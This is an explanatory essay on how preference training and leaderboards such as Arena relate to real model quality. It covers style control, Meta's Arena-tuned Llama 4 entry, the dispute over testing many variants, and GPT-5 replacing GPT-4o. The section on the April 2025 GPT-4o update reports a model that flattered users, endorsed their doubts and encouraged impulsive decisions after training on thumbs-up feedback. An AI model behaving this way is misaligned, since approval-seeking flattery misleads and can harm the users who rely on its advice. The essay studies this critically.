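Suppose that a developer has three models of different sizes and gives each of them preference training. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 38 | 20 | 30 |
| Medium | 60 | 58 | 40 | 50 |
| Large | 80 | 78 | 60 | 70 |

Across all six versions, exam score and win rate have a correlation of 0.94, because larger models do better on both measures and the differences between sizes are much larger than the effect of training. In each of the three models, training raised the win rate by 10 points and lowered the exam score by 2, so the correlation does not mean that raising a model's win rate will raise its exam score.

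Something similar seems to happen in real data. Ren and colleagues estimated the computing power used to train most of the models they studied, and it predicted Arena ratings about as well as exam scores did, with a correlation of 0.615 against 0.621. Developers who use more computing power get models that score higher on exams and that people like more, but this isn't evidence that either quality produces the other. Likewise, a weak correlation among models of similar size doesn't rule out a kind of training that improves both.

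For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of Arena led by researchers at Cohere, the team fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times, for 1,300 steps each, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena conversations. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
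|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. The MMLU losses don't grow with the amount of Arena data, and the smaller one is close to noise, so it is safer to conclude that MMLU didn't improve than that it got worse. This was supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, but it shows that a judge can come to favor a model much more often without the model improving on an exam.

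The researchers call the result overfitting to Arena. Another explanation is that training on real people's requests makes a model better at handling them, which MMLU was not designed to test. Arena objected that the experiment shows nothing about human votes, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge. The Cohere team had cited a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena, but that figure also comes from comparing different models. Frick and colleagues did use human votes in their experiment with nine copies of one Llama model, but they did not measure accuracy.

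Claims about new preference-training methods usually rest on the verdicts of LLM judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that these verdicts don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. By contrast, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 for MT-Bench.

### Separating style from substance

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, tied with much stronger models near the top of Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its matchups, particularly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed the result to GPT-4o-mini's frequent use of lists and line breaks and to Claude's tendency to refuse too many requests.

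LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran Arena, tried to measure the first of these. Its "style control" adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}$$

$f_{k,A}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in A's answer. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token difference is large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but almost negligible between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the strengths $s$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ together from the votes. A model that wins mainly because its answers are long then gets a lower strength, because the length term explains many of its wins.

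In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each feature to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. When length is left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

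An advantage of six percentage points sounds small, but it moved some models a long way because so many were nearly tied.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
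| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The model in first place stayed there, but four models that had shared sixth place ended up anywhere from fourth to eighteenth. The two small ones fell, as we would expect if their presentation had been making up for weaker content.

LMSYS calls this an observational analysis and notes that something that makes answers longer may also make them better, such as a chain of thought on a reasoning question. If preference training teaches a model to write out its working and the model then solves more math problems, style control could count part of that real improvement as style. It can also correct too little, because the four features leave out refusals and tone.

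Arena later added tone and the number of emojis to its regression. A Gemini model labelled the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy the insults. These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect which companies' models tend to write cheerful replies. When the regression included tone, emojis and formatting, Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped.

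### Llama 4 and the version made for Arena

When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for the Maverick model and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". The rating put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many people assumed that the tested version was the one they could download, then noticed that the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers seen on Arena.

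Arena released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena also added the public version of Maverick to the site. That version ranked 32nd on 11 April, according to a user's post that appears in TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

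Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and it ranked 30 places higher than the public one. The tone analysis suggests that some of this gap came from the experimental version's tone. But Meta didn't describe how the two versions differed in training, so the gap may not be due to conversational tuning alone. Meta's announcement also gives no exam score for the experimental version, so we can't tell whether the tuning reduced its accuracy.

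The same announcement says that, in training the public models, Meta found that SFT and DPO could "over-constrain" a model, so that it explored less during later reinforcement learning and became less accurate, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta therefore removed the SFT data that its own models judged easy, which was more than half of the total. It relied mainly on reinforcement learning with harder prompts, then used a light round of DPO to fix problems with response quality. Meta published no figures for the effect. In the smaller Olmo 3 Think model, by contrast, DPO before reinforcement learning helped, perhaps because the preferred answers came from a much stronger model.

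### The dispute over Arena's ratings

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later the same month. It identified 27 unreleased variants that Meta had tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google, using contests collected from the site between January and March 2025. A company that tests many variants can release the one with the best rating and never publish the others. Because ratings are noisy, the highest of several is likely to be partly luck, so it will tend to overstate how good that variant is.

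The paper and Arena disagree about how much testing multiple variants raises a rating. The paper's simulation isn't a good guide, and the paper describes it inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and elsewhere about 50 points from 20. Arena points out that the gain depends entirely on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. That is plausible if the variants are equally good, because a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equal variants should be rated about 14 points too high.

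In a small test on the site, the researchers also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097. Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlap. The margins for the two versions of the larger model also overlap slightly.

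Fresh votes will remove any advantage a variant got from luck, but an advantage that comes from visitors really liking it more will last. Picking the best of 27 variants by their Arena ratings is best-of-$n$ selection with the visitors as the reward model, so length and cheerfulness count in a variant's favour. Arena sees this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, but that depends on whether "best" means anything more than "most popular on Arena". Arena's first replies stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, objected that these replies avoided the point about picking the best of many scores.

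The paper's other main complaint is about access to data. It estimates that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the prompts people typed into the site. Those prompts are useful for preparing a model because some of them recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models and gave 40.9% instead. The paper counts fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from models that only publish their weights, at 29.7%. Together they make up 38.6%, so the paper and Arena hardly disagree about the facts.

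Cohere competes on the leaderboard and Arena runs it, so both have something at stake. Arena promised to state openly that any company may test several variants and to mark which models it has retired. It also said that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Waiting for new votes addresses the luck in a variant's score, but not selection for what visitors like.

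### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and published no experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the button-based signal contributed.

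The company had tested the update in several ways before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some felt the model was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the update because users liked it, even though experts were uneasy about it, and later called that the wrong decision.

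The trial could hardly have revealed the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and how much people used the model, and the update had been trained partly on thumbs ratings. A model that learns to earn approval by agreeing with people will do well in a test that counts approval. The offline tests couldn't detect the problem either, because a model can flatter someone's business plan and still solve every equation correctly. As far as anyone has reported, the exam scores did not fall and the preference measure improved, but the model had become worse for its users.

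OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. People press the feedback button within seconds of reading an answer, before finding out whether the advice was good. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later review, it said it would also add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

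### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in mathematics and programming, and OpenAI had trained it to be less sycophantic. Many users still asked for GPT-4o back, often because they missed its warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

The episode shows that a model can improve on exams and still disappoint some of its daily users. It doesn't show how many, because those who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to post about it, and some of the anger was about losing a familiar product without warning. Some of the disappointed users may have wanted flattery, but a person who uses a chatbot for company or for help with a novel can reasonably prefer a warmer model to one that is better at mathematics.
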